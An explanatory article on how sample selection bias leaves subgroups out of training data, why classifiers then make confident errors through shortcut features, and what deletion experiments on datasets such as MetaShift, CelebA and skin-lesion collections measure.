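# Subgroups missing from training data: sample selection bias, confident errors and the search for unknown unknowns

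## How biased sampling leaves a subgroup out of the training data

Sample selection bias is a fault in data collection in which a case's chance of being included depends on its characteristics. Economists and statisticians know it from surveys, where the people who answer differ from those who do not. It also affects machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from examples. If part of the population is missing from the examples, the rule may fail on that part, and developers may not notice because they usually test the rule on examples from the same collection.

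*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example of a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. All the dogs in its training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Nose shape and whiskers would tell the two animals apart, but so does colour, so a program that uses colour alone makes no mistakes in training. When it later receives photographs of animals of every colour, it labels a white dog a cat with high confidence, and it labels a black cat a dog.

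The *features* of a case, written x, are the properties the program receives as input, here the contents of the photograph. The *label*, y, is the correct answer, cat or dog. Training produces a *model*, which returns a predicted label and a probability for that label, called the model's *confidence*. An output of "cat, 0.97" has a confidence of 0.97 whether or not the animal is a cat. A *subgroup* is any part of the population that shares some property, such as dogs that are white.

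A distribution assigns a probability to each combination of features and label. The training distribution describes the process that supplied the training examples, and the test distribution describes the cases on which people will use the model. Developers commonly hold back part of their collection, say a fifth of the photographs, as a test set, but despite its name this set follows the training distribution. In the example, it contains no white dogs or black cats, so the model that classifies by colour scores 100% on it.

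### The selection variable

Formal work on the problem began in econometrics. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that fitting a regression to a selected sample produces the same kind of error as misspecifying the equation, and applied the idea to a model of women's labour supply. His correction begins by estimating the probability that an observation enters the sample. It works only for linear regression, and Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, set out to remove that limit.

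Zadrozny attaches a third variable, s, to every case, which equals 1 if the case enters the collection and 0 if it does not. The population then consists of triples (x, y, s), and the learning program receives only those with s = 1. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) also uses this variable. In one of its examples, s indicates whether a patient in the United States attended one particular hospital, which may depend on income, education and disability. The effect of the selection depends on how s relates to the features and the label, and Zadrozny distinguishes four possibilities.

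1. Selection depends on neither: P(s | x, y) = P(s). A clerk draws photographs by lottery from all the pet photographs in a country. The sample is free of bias.
2. Selection depends on the features only: P(s | x, y) = P(s | x). Biologists who want to predict whether a species lives at a site have more records from regions that are easy to reach. Given the characteristics of the site, the presence of the animal plays no part in whether anyone surveyed it.
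3. Selection depends on the label only: P(s | x, y) = P(s | y). A collector keeps every cat photograph but only half of the dog photographs, choosing the half at random. The proportion of dogs is now wrong, though the dogs in the collection still look like dogs in general.
4. Selection depends on both, and no independence holds. Wages are the classic example, which appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2000* (2000), the announcement of Heckman's Nobel prize. Researchers have wages only for people who work, and people choose to work for reasons that researchers cannot observe. Those reasons may include the wage itself.

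Methods exist for correcting selection that depends only on the label, since it changes only the proportions of the labels. But when selection depends on both the features and the label, Zadrozny sees no hope of learning the link between them from the selected sample alone. The developer would need additional variables that govern selection, recorded even for the cases that never entered the collection.

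Zadrozny considers selection that depends only on the features, x, the most important case for classifiers. This case requires x to include every variable that drives selection. For example, if a model predicts the side effects of a treatment, its features must include everything doctors consider when deciding who receives the treatment, even variables that have no bearing on side effects. Developers often lack some of these variables. Zadrozny argues that the assumption is at least more realistic than the usual one, that selection depends on nothing.

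Selection on features alone produces *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and use but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, note that the shift can also arise without selection, as data age. They give the example of a model trained on data from the 1980s to predict Americans' height from their weight. But if people have since grown heavier without growing taller, the relation between weight and height has itself changed, and the case is no longer covariate shift.

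In the cats and dogs example, the effect of the biased sampling depends on which features the model uses. If the model uses the whole photograph, selection depends on the features alone, because a photograph of a white dog already shows that the animal is a dog. If it uses only colour, selection also depends on the label, because the collector kept the white cats and dropped the white dogs. P(y | x) is therefore stable for a model that uses the whole photograph but changes greatly for one that uses only colour. So even though covariate shift holds for the full photographs, a model can still learn a relation that fails outside the training data.

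### Rare subgroups and absent ones

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs, with their labels, that it can produce with probability above zero. Because selection only removes cases, the support of the training distribution lies within that of the test distribution, as Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) observe in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*. The two supports may be equal, or the training support may be smaller.

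If collectors keep one white dog in a thousand, white dogs are *under-represented*. Their selection probability is small but above zero, so they remain in the training support. If collectors keep none, the probability is zero and white dogs drop out of the training support. They are then an *absent* subgroup, one with no training examples.

Much of the theory of correcting selection bias covers only under-representation. Cortes and colleagues assume that every point in the population has a non-zero chance of selection. Liu and colleagues call the same condition "common support", meaning that any combination of features, selection variables and outcome that can occur in the population can also occur among the selected cases. They warn that the condition can fail in samples of limited size. Reweighting the training examples, the standard correction, depends on this condition, which does not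 hold when a subgroup's selection probability is zero.

Under-representation is a milder problem than complete absence, but more data does not always fix it. Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a public collection of records about individuals, by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as people over 30. With logistic regression, which estimates P(y | x) directly, the extra error from training on the biased sample shrank as the sample grew. With naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another given the label, the error rate rose as the biased sample grew. Both methods had some people over 30 to learn from. If the selection probability for that group had been zero, Zadrozny's guarantee for logistic regression would not have held.

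A subgroup can also be missing by chance. Suppose one pet photograph in 2,000 shows a hairless cat, and a developer picks 500 photographs at random. The probability of getting no hairless cats is about 78%. With 10,000 photographs, it falls below 1%, and the developer can expect five hairless cats. Chung and colleagues call examples missing by chance "benign", because their absence does not systematically shift the training distribution and so does little harm to the model. They call examples "malignant" if they are missing because of a systematic difference between the training and deployment distributions. More data from the same source can fill the benign gaps but not the malignant ones. For example, if the source holds only black dogs, collecting more photographs from it will not add a white dog.

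"Benign" fairly describes the effect on average accuracy, but a model trained with 500 photographs may do badly on hairless cats. The developer also can't tell from the dataset alone whether a subgroup is missing by chance or because of systematic bias. Finding out requires knowing how the data were collected or comparing the dataset with a second source.

### How collection leaves people out

The United States census is meant to count everyone, and a follow-up survey checks the count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025) lists four kinds of people the Census Bureau considers hard to count. Some are hard to locate because they want to remain hidden or their homes are not on the Bureau's address list. People who move often or have no home are hard to contact. People who distrust the government are hard to persuade, and language,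 literacy, illness or technology can make people hard to interview.

The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) estimated that the 2020 census undercounted the Black population by 3.30%, the Hispanic population by 4.99%, and American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations by 5.64%. By these estimates, the groups are only slightly under-represented. But each rate is an average over people whose chances of being counted vary widely. A family that avoids officials and lives at an unlisted address may have almost no chance of being counted, and repeating the same procedure on a larger scale would not improve it. Chung and colleagues use the census to make this point, as they are concerned with cases that are missing entirely as well as those that are under-represented.

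Health records are not even meant to cover everyone. Ferryman and Pitcan (2018) conducted 21 interviews with researchers, ethicists, technologists and patient advocates for *Fairness in Precision Medicine*, and point out that electronic records include only the people someone has entered. Lisa Parker, a bioethicist at the University of Pittsburgh, told them that the data will be biased as long as a "systematically describable group" remains outside the health care system. Such interviews don't measure the bias, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a person who never sees a doctor leaves no record. *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* lists uninsured women, women in remote rural areas and undocumented immigrants among those affected in pregnancy care.

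Whole countries can be missing from a dataset, and patients can also be excluded after their data is collected. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, observe that poorer settings may lack the money or infrastructure to compile datasets, which leaves out entire populations and regions. They also describe curators who delete the records of patients who do not fit a majority category, such as those whose gender is neither male nor female. If a curator applies such a rule without exception, these patients have zero probability of selection, however many of them the hospital treated.

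Skin image datasets come closest to a documented case of a missing subgroup. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (2021), a systematic review, found 21 open datasets containing 106,950 images. According to an account of the review from NCRI, a British cancer research partnership, only 1,585 images recorded the patient's ethnicity, and none of those showed a person of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background. These groups may still appear in the remaining images, where ethnicity was not recorded. Labelling has not improved much since. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a later survey of reviews, counted 35 public datasets, of which three included annotations of skin tone. Developers using the others have no skin tone records to show whether dark skin is rare in the data or missing entirely.

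### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Researchers often call these gaps "unknown unknowns", a phrase borrowed from the American politician Donald Rumsfeld. They use it for two different things.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, apply the term "unknown unknowns" to a model's confident errors. Their example is a system that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. A page with a middling score is a known unknown, because the operators can see that the system has no clear answer and ask a person to check. If the system confidently passes a hateful page, nothing prompts a check, and the operators may never learn of the mistake. Rare kinds of hate speech are a particular danger because designers overlook them. Attenberg and colleagues cite real examples of hatred of dwarves and of data miners. They also found that such errors tended to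 form coherent areas that the model missed, rather than isolated oddities. Lakkaraju and colleagues define an unknown unknown more precisely, as a case that the model labels wrongly with confidence above a chosen threshold. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses the same definition.

Chung and colleagues define unknown unknowns in terms of data, without reference to a model's predictions. If S is the training set and T is the set of cases on which people will use the model, the unknown unknowns are U = T − S, the cases in T that are not in S. The modeller doesn't know how many there are or what their features look like.

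A *confident error* is a wrong prediction made with confidence above a set threshold. A *missing example* is a case that occurs at deployment but not in the training data.

An example can be a missing example, a confident error, or both. A black dog whose photograph happened not to enter the collection is a missing example, but a model that goes by colour correctly labels it a dog. If a training set of a thousand photographs includes a single white dog, a model that relies heavily on colour may still label that photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.95. With the threshold at 0.9, this is a confident error even though the example was in the training data. The white dog in the original story is both a missing example and a confident error. A stricter threshold or a better model might stop it from being a confident error, but it remains a missing example until somebody adds its photograph to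 the training set.

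## Why a model is confident and wrong on a subgroup it never saw

In the cats and dogs example, colour is a *shortcut feature*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the whole population. It became one because the training data has no white dogs or black cats.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of the same pattern in neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple adjustable units. One network recognised cows on grassland but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

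A rule based on shape fits the cat and dog photographs as well as the shortcut does, so the shortcut doesn't make an error inevitable. Whether the model labels the white dog a cat depends on which rule it learns, and its confidence in that mistake depends on how the rule extends to animals unlike the training examples. A small case is enough to work out both by hand.

### The example in numbers

Suppose the program receives two numbers for each animal. Colour is +2 if the animal is not black and −2 if it is. Shape, which stands for the nose, whiskers and so on, is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Every cat in the training data is then (2, 1) and every dog is (−2, −1). A white dog would be (2, −1) and a black cat (−2, 1).

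Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score:

score = a × colour + b × shape

It then converts the score to a probability, P(cat) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A positive score means "cat", a negative one means "dog", and the further the score is from zero, the more confident the model is. A training cat scores 2a + b and a training dog scores −(2a + b). The training data therefore constrain only the sum 2a + b, and very different values of a and b can give the same sum. In the table, k is any positive number.

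| Rule | Weights (colour, shape) | Score of a training cat | Score of a white dog | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | (2.5k, 0) | 5k | 5k, "cat" | 2.5k |
| Mostly colour | (2k, k) | 5k | 3k, "cat" | about 2.24k |
| Shape only | (0, 5k) | 5k | −5k, "dog" | 5k |

All three rules make the same predictions on the training data with the same confidence, but only the last is correct for white dogs.

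Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with some weights and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that most reduces the loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Each cat pushes the weights in the direction of its own features, (2, 1). Each dog pushes them in the direction opposite to its features, which is again (2, 1). If both weights start at zero, they can only ever move along that line, so training produces the weights k(2, 1), the "mostly colour" rule. (With equal numbers of cats and dogs, adding an intercept to the score would change nothing, since the pushes on it cancel.)

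A training animal then has a score of size 5k, and a white dog scores 3k towards "cat". Once training has made the model 90% confident about its training examples, it calls the white dog a cat with 79% confidence. This rises to about 94% at 99% training confidence, and about 98% at 99.9%. More training on the same photographs therefore makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The model also calls a black cat a dog, with the same confidence at each stage.

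The model's confidence is a little lower on the white dog than on the training animals, because the dog's shape counts weakly against the label "cat". But confidence doesn't have to drop on unfamiliar inputs. A dog with a colour reading of 4, further from black than anything in the collection, gets a score of 7k, so the model's confidence that this dog is a cat is higher than its confidence about any cat it trained on.

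These figures depend on how the features are encoded. If colour took the values +c and −c, the training score would be k(c² + 1) and the white dog's score would be k(c² − 1). At c = 1 the white dog's score would be zero, favouring neither class, and below 1 the model would correctly classify it as a dog. Colour outweighs shape in the example because it varies over a wider range. That is an assumption, and experiments are needed to show whether real networks behave as if it were true.

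### Why held-out photographs cannot reveal the error

A test set held back from the same collection contains only animals at (2, 1) and (−2, −1). For each animal, the three rules in the table return the same label and probability, so accuracy, loss and every other statistic computed from the model's outputs on the test set are identical for all three. A larger test set from the same source has the same defect, and so does cross-validation, which rotates the photographs between training and testing.

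Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures correctly when they were arranged the same way, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned locations. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, because the moons were smaller. They write that the network cannot possibly infer the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut from its training data.

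*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable, but the models may behave very differently in use. Something as minor as the random seed that sets the starting weights can cause the difference. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) addresses this problem in medical imaging.

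Held-out data can't fix the confidence either. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every score by a constant T chosen to minimize the loss on held-out examples. In the cats and dogs case, the model gets every held-out photograph right, so a smaller T always gives a lower loss, and the correction would make the model even more confident that the white dog is a cat. No positive T could change the label, because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

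### Why training settles on the shortcut

When the data leave the choice of rule open, the training method and the model's design determine which rule the model learns. Machine learning researchers call this built-in preference for some rules over others *inductive bias*. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a version of the cats and dogs example on real networks. They built training sets in which several features, such as the colour, shape and size of a simple figure, each predicted the label perfectly. They left out every combination in which the features pointed to different labels, then tested the networks on those combinations.

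All three kinds of network classified nearly 100% of the test images by colour. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer recognised the other features with only 33% accuracy, which is chance with three labels. The third network, a ResNet, picked up a little of size, shape and orientation. The ranking of features held over ten runs from different starting weights. On photographs of faces, no feature dominated to the same degree, but the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. A gap in a face dataset can therefore push a model towards using ethnicity, the feature its developers would least like it to use.

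Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by simplicity. Colour takes a shorter description than shape, and many more settings of a network's weights implement a short rule than a long one, so training is more likely to arrive at a short rule. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues that shows how strong this preference can be. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation and averaging several networks did not change this.

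Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The total has two parts:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × average cost of the rule's mispredictions

In this theory, a network trained on few examples learns a simple shortcut. As the number of examples grows, the shortcut's mistakes add up, until a more complicated and more accurate rule takes fewer bits in total, counting both the rule and its mistakes. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and a shape rule takes 1,100. If the colour rule's mistakes add a tenth of a bit per photograph, the shape rule has the smaller total after 10,000 photographs. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with added watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched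 features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

When the subgroup is absent, however, the colour rule makes no mistakes in training. Its second term is zero for any N, so the shape rule never has the lower total. The theory's encouraging result about large datasets applies only to shortcuts that sometimes fail in the training data.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an account of how networks train. Once a network predicts the ordinary examples well, they contribute little to the weight updates. The few examples that contradict the shortcut can then dominate those updates, but a collection without white dogs has no such examples.

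A few training examples that contradict a shortcut don't guarantee that a model will learn the real rule. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two features agree, but a third feature usually predicts it by itself. They prove that the network learns the third feature first, and exponentially fast, which suppresses learning of the real rule. If the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks quickly enough as the number of features grows, accuracy on that minority tends to zero and accuracy on the remaining examples tends to one. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule if the shortcut weren't there. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when the share of counter-examples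 is fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule but keeps the shortcut as well.

### Confidence that keeps growing

The drift along (2, 1) in the worked example is a case of a general theorem. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) covers linear models trained on data that some linear rule classifies perfectly. It proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the rule with the largest *margin*, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, wherever the weights start. This rule also has the shortest weight vector for a given training score, so the table above lists lengths, and "Mostly colour" has the shortest.

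The theorem also shows that after t steps the weights are roughly the maximum-margin weights multiplied by log t. In the example the maximum-margin weights are (0.4, 0.2), so a training cat's score grows like log t and the white dog's like 0.6 log t. Both scores keep growing because the loss on a training example is never quite zero, and larger weights always reduce it a little further.

The loss rises without limit on points that the maximum-margin rule gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the average loss on them more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes, but its larger weights increased the loss on those that remained. This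 increase showed up in the held-out loss because the held-out images included some that the network got wrong. If a validation set contains no white dogs, its loss can't reveal mistakes on them.

The proof covers linear models and some restricted kinds of network, and it depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, does not converge to the same rule. So the theorem explains the example exactly, but it only suggests how large networks might behave.

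Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, showed that the preference for large margins can do harm even when the training data include counter-examples. In their simulation, one feature always gave the correct label. Another, the shortcut, had a scale ten times larger and agreed with the label 90% of the time. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but got fewer than 40% right on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training set and fitted the exceptions with random noise in the other features.

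Puli and colleagues propose training losses that favour equal scores for all examples, and prove that in their linear setting a model trained with these losses uses only the reliable feature. This remedy works only if the training data contain exceptions. In the cats and dogs example, all three rules give every training animal a score of the same size, 5k, so favouring equal scores doesn't help to choose between colour and shape.

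Stopping training early limits the growth of the weights. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, when the logistic model is correct for the data, gradient descent is calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) if stopped early but not if run to the limit. The proof applies to cases from the training distribution. For the white dog, stopping at 90% training confidence lowers the model's confidence in its wrong answer from 94% to 79% but does not correct the answer.

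### What Zadrozny's guarantee requires

A model that sees both colour and shape here faces selection on the features alone. Zadrozny states that this kind of selection does not affect logistic regression, apart from leaving it fewer examples to learn from. If selection depends only on x, then P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x), so a method that estimates this probability directly estimates the same thing in the sample as in the population. In one of Zadrozny's illustrations, a sample with very few points at one end of a line still yields the correct curve.

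But the guarantee requires a selection probability above zero, and for white dogs it is zero. No selected case has the features (2, −1), so P(y | x, s = 1) is undefined there, and the model's output for a white dog is extrapolation. Zadrozny attaches the same condition to the hard-margin support vector machine, which computes the maximum-margin rule directly and would also give colour twice the weight of shape in this example.

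The true relation between features and label must also be one that logistic regression can represent (the model is *correctly specified*), and the sample must determine a single set of weights (the model is *identifiable*). In the example as it stands, shape determines the label with certainty, and a logistic curve reaches certainty only with infinite weights.

The first problem goes away if the labels are slightly noisy, so that an animal with a cat's shape carries the label "cat" 99.3% of the time and one with a dog's shape 0.7% of the time. Logistic regression with weights (0, 5) now describes the population exactly. Given unlimited training data, gradient descent raises 2a + b to 5 and stops there. But the data still don't determine a and b separately. Starting from zero, training ends at (2, 1), and the model gives the white dog a 95% chance of being a cat when the true figure is 0.7%.

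This version fails even though it has the right kind of model, endless data and no overtraining. It fails because the selection probability is zero, so colour and shape always vary together in the training data. If collectors had kept one white dog in a million, the same method would eventually reach (0, 5) with unlimited data.

### Neural networks away from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network becomes more confident as inputs move far from the training data. A ReLU unit returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies a linear rule in each. An input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there,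 the gap between the top class's score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the confidence tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes share the same linear rule in a region.

Hein and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, which can't be scaled up indefinitely because pixel values have a maximum. They also tested images by scaling up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident about it, then cutting the pixel values back to the permitted range. On each of four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of these noise images.

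Overconfidence was less severe on natural images from other datasets. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which has different classes of object. Average confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but still far above the 0.10 of a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes.

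The white dog is a harder case than any of these because it isn't far from the training data. It shares its colour with the training cats and its shape with the training dogs. Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues contrast with ReLU networks, wouldn't necessarily do better here. Their scores fade with distance from the training examples, so far away their confidence falls to an even split between the classes. But the white dog, at (2, −1), is 2 units from the nearest cat and 4 from the nearest dog, so a model that relies on distance may also label it a cat.

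Hein and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained networks to give low confidence on noise. Average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10 for the CIFAR-10 network, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 for the CIFAR-100 network. A later method, in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class that provably dominates the prediction far from the training data. This guarantee also concerns distant inputs, while the error on the white dog comes from a wrong rule applied near the training data.

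Recent work on calibration supports the view that corrections fitted to familiar data don't carry over to unfamiliar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large satellite-imagery models on images degraded by cloud and measures their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Under moderately severe cloud, the gap for one set of models was 0.400 before temperature scaling fitted on clear images and 0.403 after it. Ensembles, which average several models, helped somewhat. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a method that tracks distance from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

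*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method that gave lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also reports good calibration for a language model on question sets it wasn't fine-tuned on. These are real gains, but blur and cloud degrade an image without making a false rule appear to fit it, and an average over a whole test set can hide poor calibration on one subgroup. An ensemble of cat and dog classifiers would help little if every member had learned to tell the animals apart by colour, because they would all give the same wrong answer for the white dog.

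### When the model gets an unseen subgroup right

Many subgroups missing from the training data cause no errors. For example, the collection has white and brown cats but no ginger ones. A ginger cat is not black, so its features are (2, 1). The model labels it correctly and with full confidence because the learned rule happens to hold for ginger cats too. The next section covers how often this is true of real subgroups.

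A model's design can also prevent it from learning a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned to sort stars and moons by location, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. Designers can only block a shortcut this way if they know what it is.

The more general protection is knowledge from elsewhere, usually gained by *pretraining* on a large and varied collection before training on the task. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a pretrained model already contains part of the description of shape, so a rule based on shape needs a shorter additional description. This is the only term in their formula that can still favour shape when colour always predicts the right label in training. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and larger pretraining collections tend to improve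 both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data.

In the worked example, pretraining can help at first, but the benefit can wear off. Suppose pretraining leaves the weights at (−1, 2), which favours shape. Training on the biased photographs adds k(2, 1) as before, and the training animals' scores are still of size 5k. The white dog's score is now 3k − 4, so the model correctly classifies it as a dog while k is below 4/3. When k reaches 4/3, confidence on the training animals is about 99.87%. Beyond that, the model classifies the white dog as a cat again, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies, because the starting weights make no difference in the long run. A developer who stops fine-tuning early keeps the benefit, but the held-out photographs would not show when to stop.

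A network may contain useful features that it appears to ignore. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also uses the images that joined digits to photographs. Keeping only the top-ranked components of the trained networks shows that they had learned something about the cars and trucks. To use that knowledge, a developer would still need a reason to prefer the photograph to the digit, which the original training set does not provide.

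## How large the errors on left-out subgroups are

In the worked example, the model gets ginger cats right and white dogs wrong, although it trained on neither. Three kinds of study measure errors on real subgroups. In a deletion experiment, researchers remove a subgroup from the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained on the full data, using the same test set. In a transfer test, they test a model on a hospital, country or population absent from its training data. In an audit, they test a finished system whose training data they know only in part.

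Only deletion experiments can show that a subgroup's absence from the training data caused the errors. A model may do badly at a new hospital because that hospital's images are harder to read, in which case training on them might not have helped. Auditors face the same problem, and they often can't tell whether a subgroup was absent from the training data or just rare.

### Deleting a group on purpose

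*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reports an experiment on MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog photographs with 2,276 for training and 874 for testing. The photographs fall into four groups: cats indoors, cats outdoors, dogs indoors and dogs outdoors. Cats are more often indoors and dogs outdoors, so the background is a partly reliable shortcut for telling them apart. The researchers deleted one group at a time from the training and validation data and left the test set unchanged. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the model's accuracies on the four groups.

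Worst-group accuracy was 63.0% when no group was deleted from the training data. It fell to 49.0% without outdoor cats and to 48.3% without indoor dogs, the two groups that contradict the shortcut. It was 64.3% without outdoor dogs and rose to 80.3% without indoor cats. Every group scores at least as high as the worst one, so this last model classified at least 80% of indoor cats correctly, although its training photographs for this task included none.

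Leaving out one group can be harmless. If the collection in the worked example included white dogs but no black cats, colour would no longer separate the classes, and the maximum-margin rule would use shape alone. The model would then label black cats correctly without training on any. The results for outdoor cats and indoor dogs suggest that real networks don't always label a missing group correctly.

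The same procedure did more damage on three other datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy after ordinary training.

| Task (dataset) | Training examples | Nothing deleted | One group deleted, average | Range across deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog (MetaShift) | 2,276 | 63.0% | 60.5% | 48.3% to 80.3% |
| Land bird or water bird (Waterbirds) | 4,795 | 62.3% | 43.0% | 28.0% to 67.0% |
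| Blond or not (CelebA) | 162,770 | 52.0% | 39.0% | 4.0% to 86.7% |
| How two sentences relate (MultiNLI) | 206,175 | 68.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% to 20.0% |

In MultiNLI, the model classifies one sentence as contradicting another, following from it or doing neither. The six groups combine these three labels with the presence or absence of negation words such as "never". When the researchers deleted contradictions without negation words from the training data, worst-group accuracy was 0.0%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The average over the six groups was 67.0%, so the other five averaged about 80%. This is probably because every remaining contradiction in the training data contained a negation word, so a model could make no mistakes in training while never answering "contradiction" without one.

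Overall accuracy can hide such failures even when the test set includes the missing group. A model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond men removed was right about 96.0% of the test photographs but only 27.7% of those in its worst group. Blond men make up less than 1% of the original training set, and their share of the test set is also too small to affect the average much.

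These experiments hold the test set fixed, but deletion also changes the size of the training set and the balance of its labels. The worst result on CelebA, 4.0%, came from deleting blond women. This left 1,387 photographs of blond people, all men, which made up about 1% of the remaining training set. Some of that loss probably comes from the shortage of blond people in general.

Training details can affect accuracy as much as deleting a subgroup does. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 82.1% for ordinary training on the complete MetaShift data, against the 63.0% above. This 19-point difference between two sets of experiments is larger than the loss from any single deletion in MetaShift. A measured effect of deletion is therefore meaningful only when the same researchers trained the models with and without the subgroup in the same way.

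In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 photographs by the perceived ethnicity and sex of each face, and trained a detector to find the faces. They left Asian, Black or Indian faces out of training while keeping the number of training images constant, and measured recall, the share of faces in the test set that the detector found. Each result averages three training runs.

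When training left out Black faces, the detector found 83.5% of the Black faces in the test set, compared with 85.7% when training left out Asian faces and 86.5% when it left out Indian faces. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not measurably reduce detection of the omitted group. The detector found 92.0% of Asian faces after training without any, slightly more than when another group was missing. Black faces had the lowest recall in every case. Even when the training data included them, their recall was 3 to 6 points below that of the other groups, a larger gap than the 2 to 3 point drop from leaving them out.

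These small effects fit the account of shortcuts in the previous section. A face is labelled a face whatever the person's ethnicity, so leaving out one ethnicity does not create a false rule for separating faces from backgrounds. The detector only needs to extend what it learned from other faces to the left-out group.

Deleting one sex also had a small effect. Recall for women fell from 76.0% to 74.5% when the training data excluded women, and recall for men fell from 73.0% to 71.1% when it excluded men. Deleting women narrowed the gap between the sexes, because the detector had been better at finding women. This would score as an improvement on a fairness measure based only on the gap, even though the detector had become worse for women and no better for men.

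Leaving out one sex appears to matter more in skin cancer classification. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets of about 3,500 lesions, half of them malignant, from men only or from women only. They tested the models on 1,264 lesions, split equally between the sexes, and repeated the procedure with five random selections of data. With ordinary training, models trained only on men did substantially worse on women than on men, while models trained only on women did worse on men by a smaller margin. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few results, so the direction of the gaps is clearer than their size.

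*Representation Matters* (2021) reports a related experiment that removed the source studies of a skin lesion dataset one at a time. Accuracy on a study fell when its images were left out of training. But adding other studies did not always help, particularly when their images differed from those of the target population.

### New hospitals, countries and cameras

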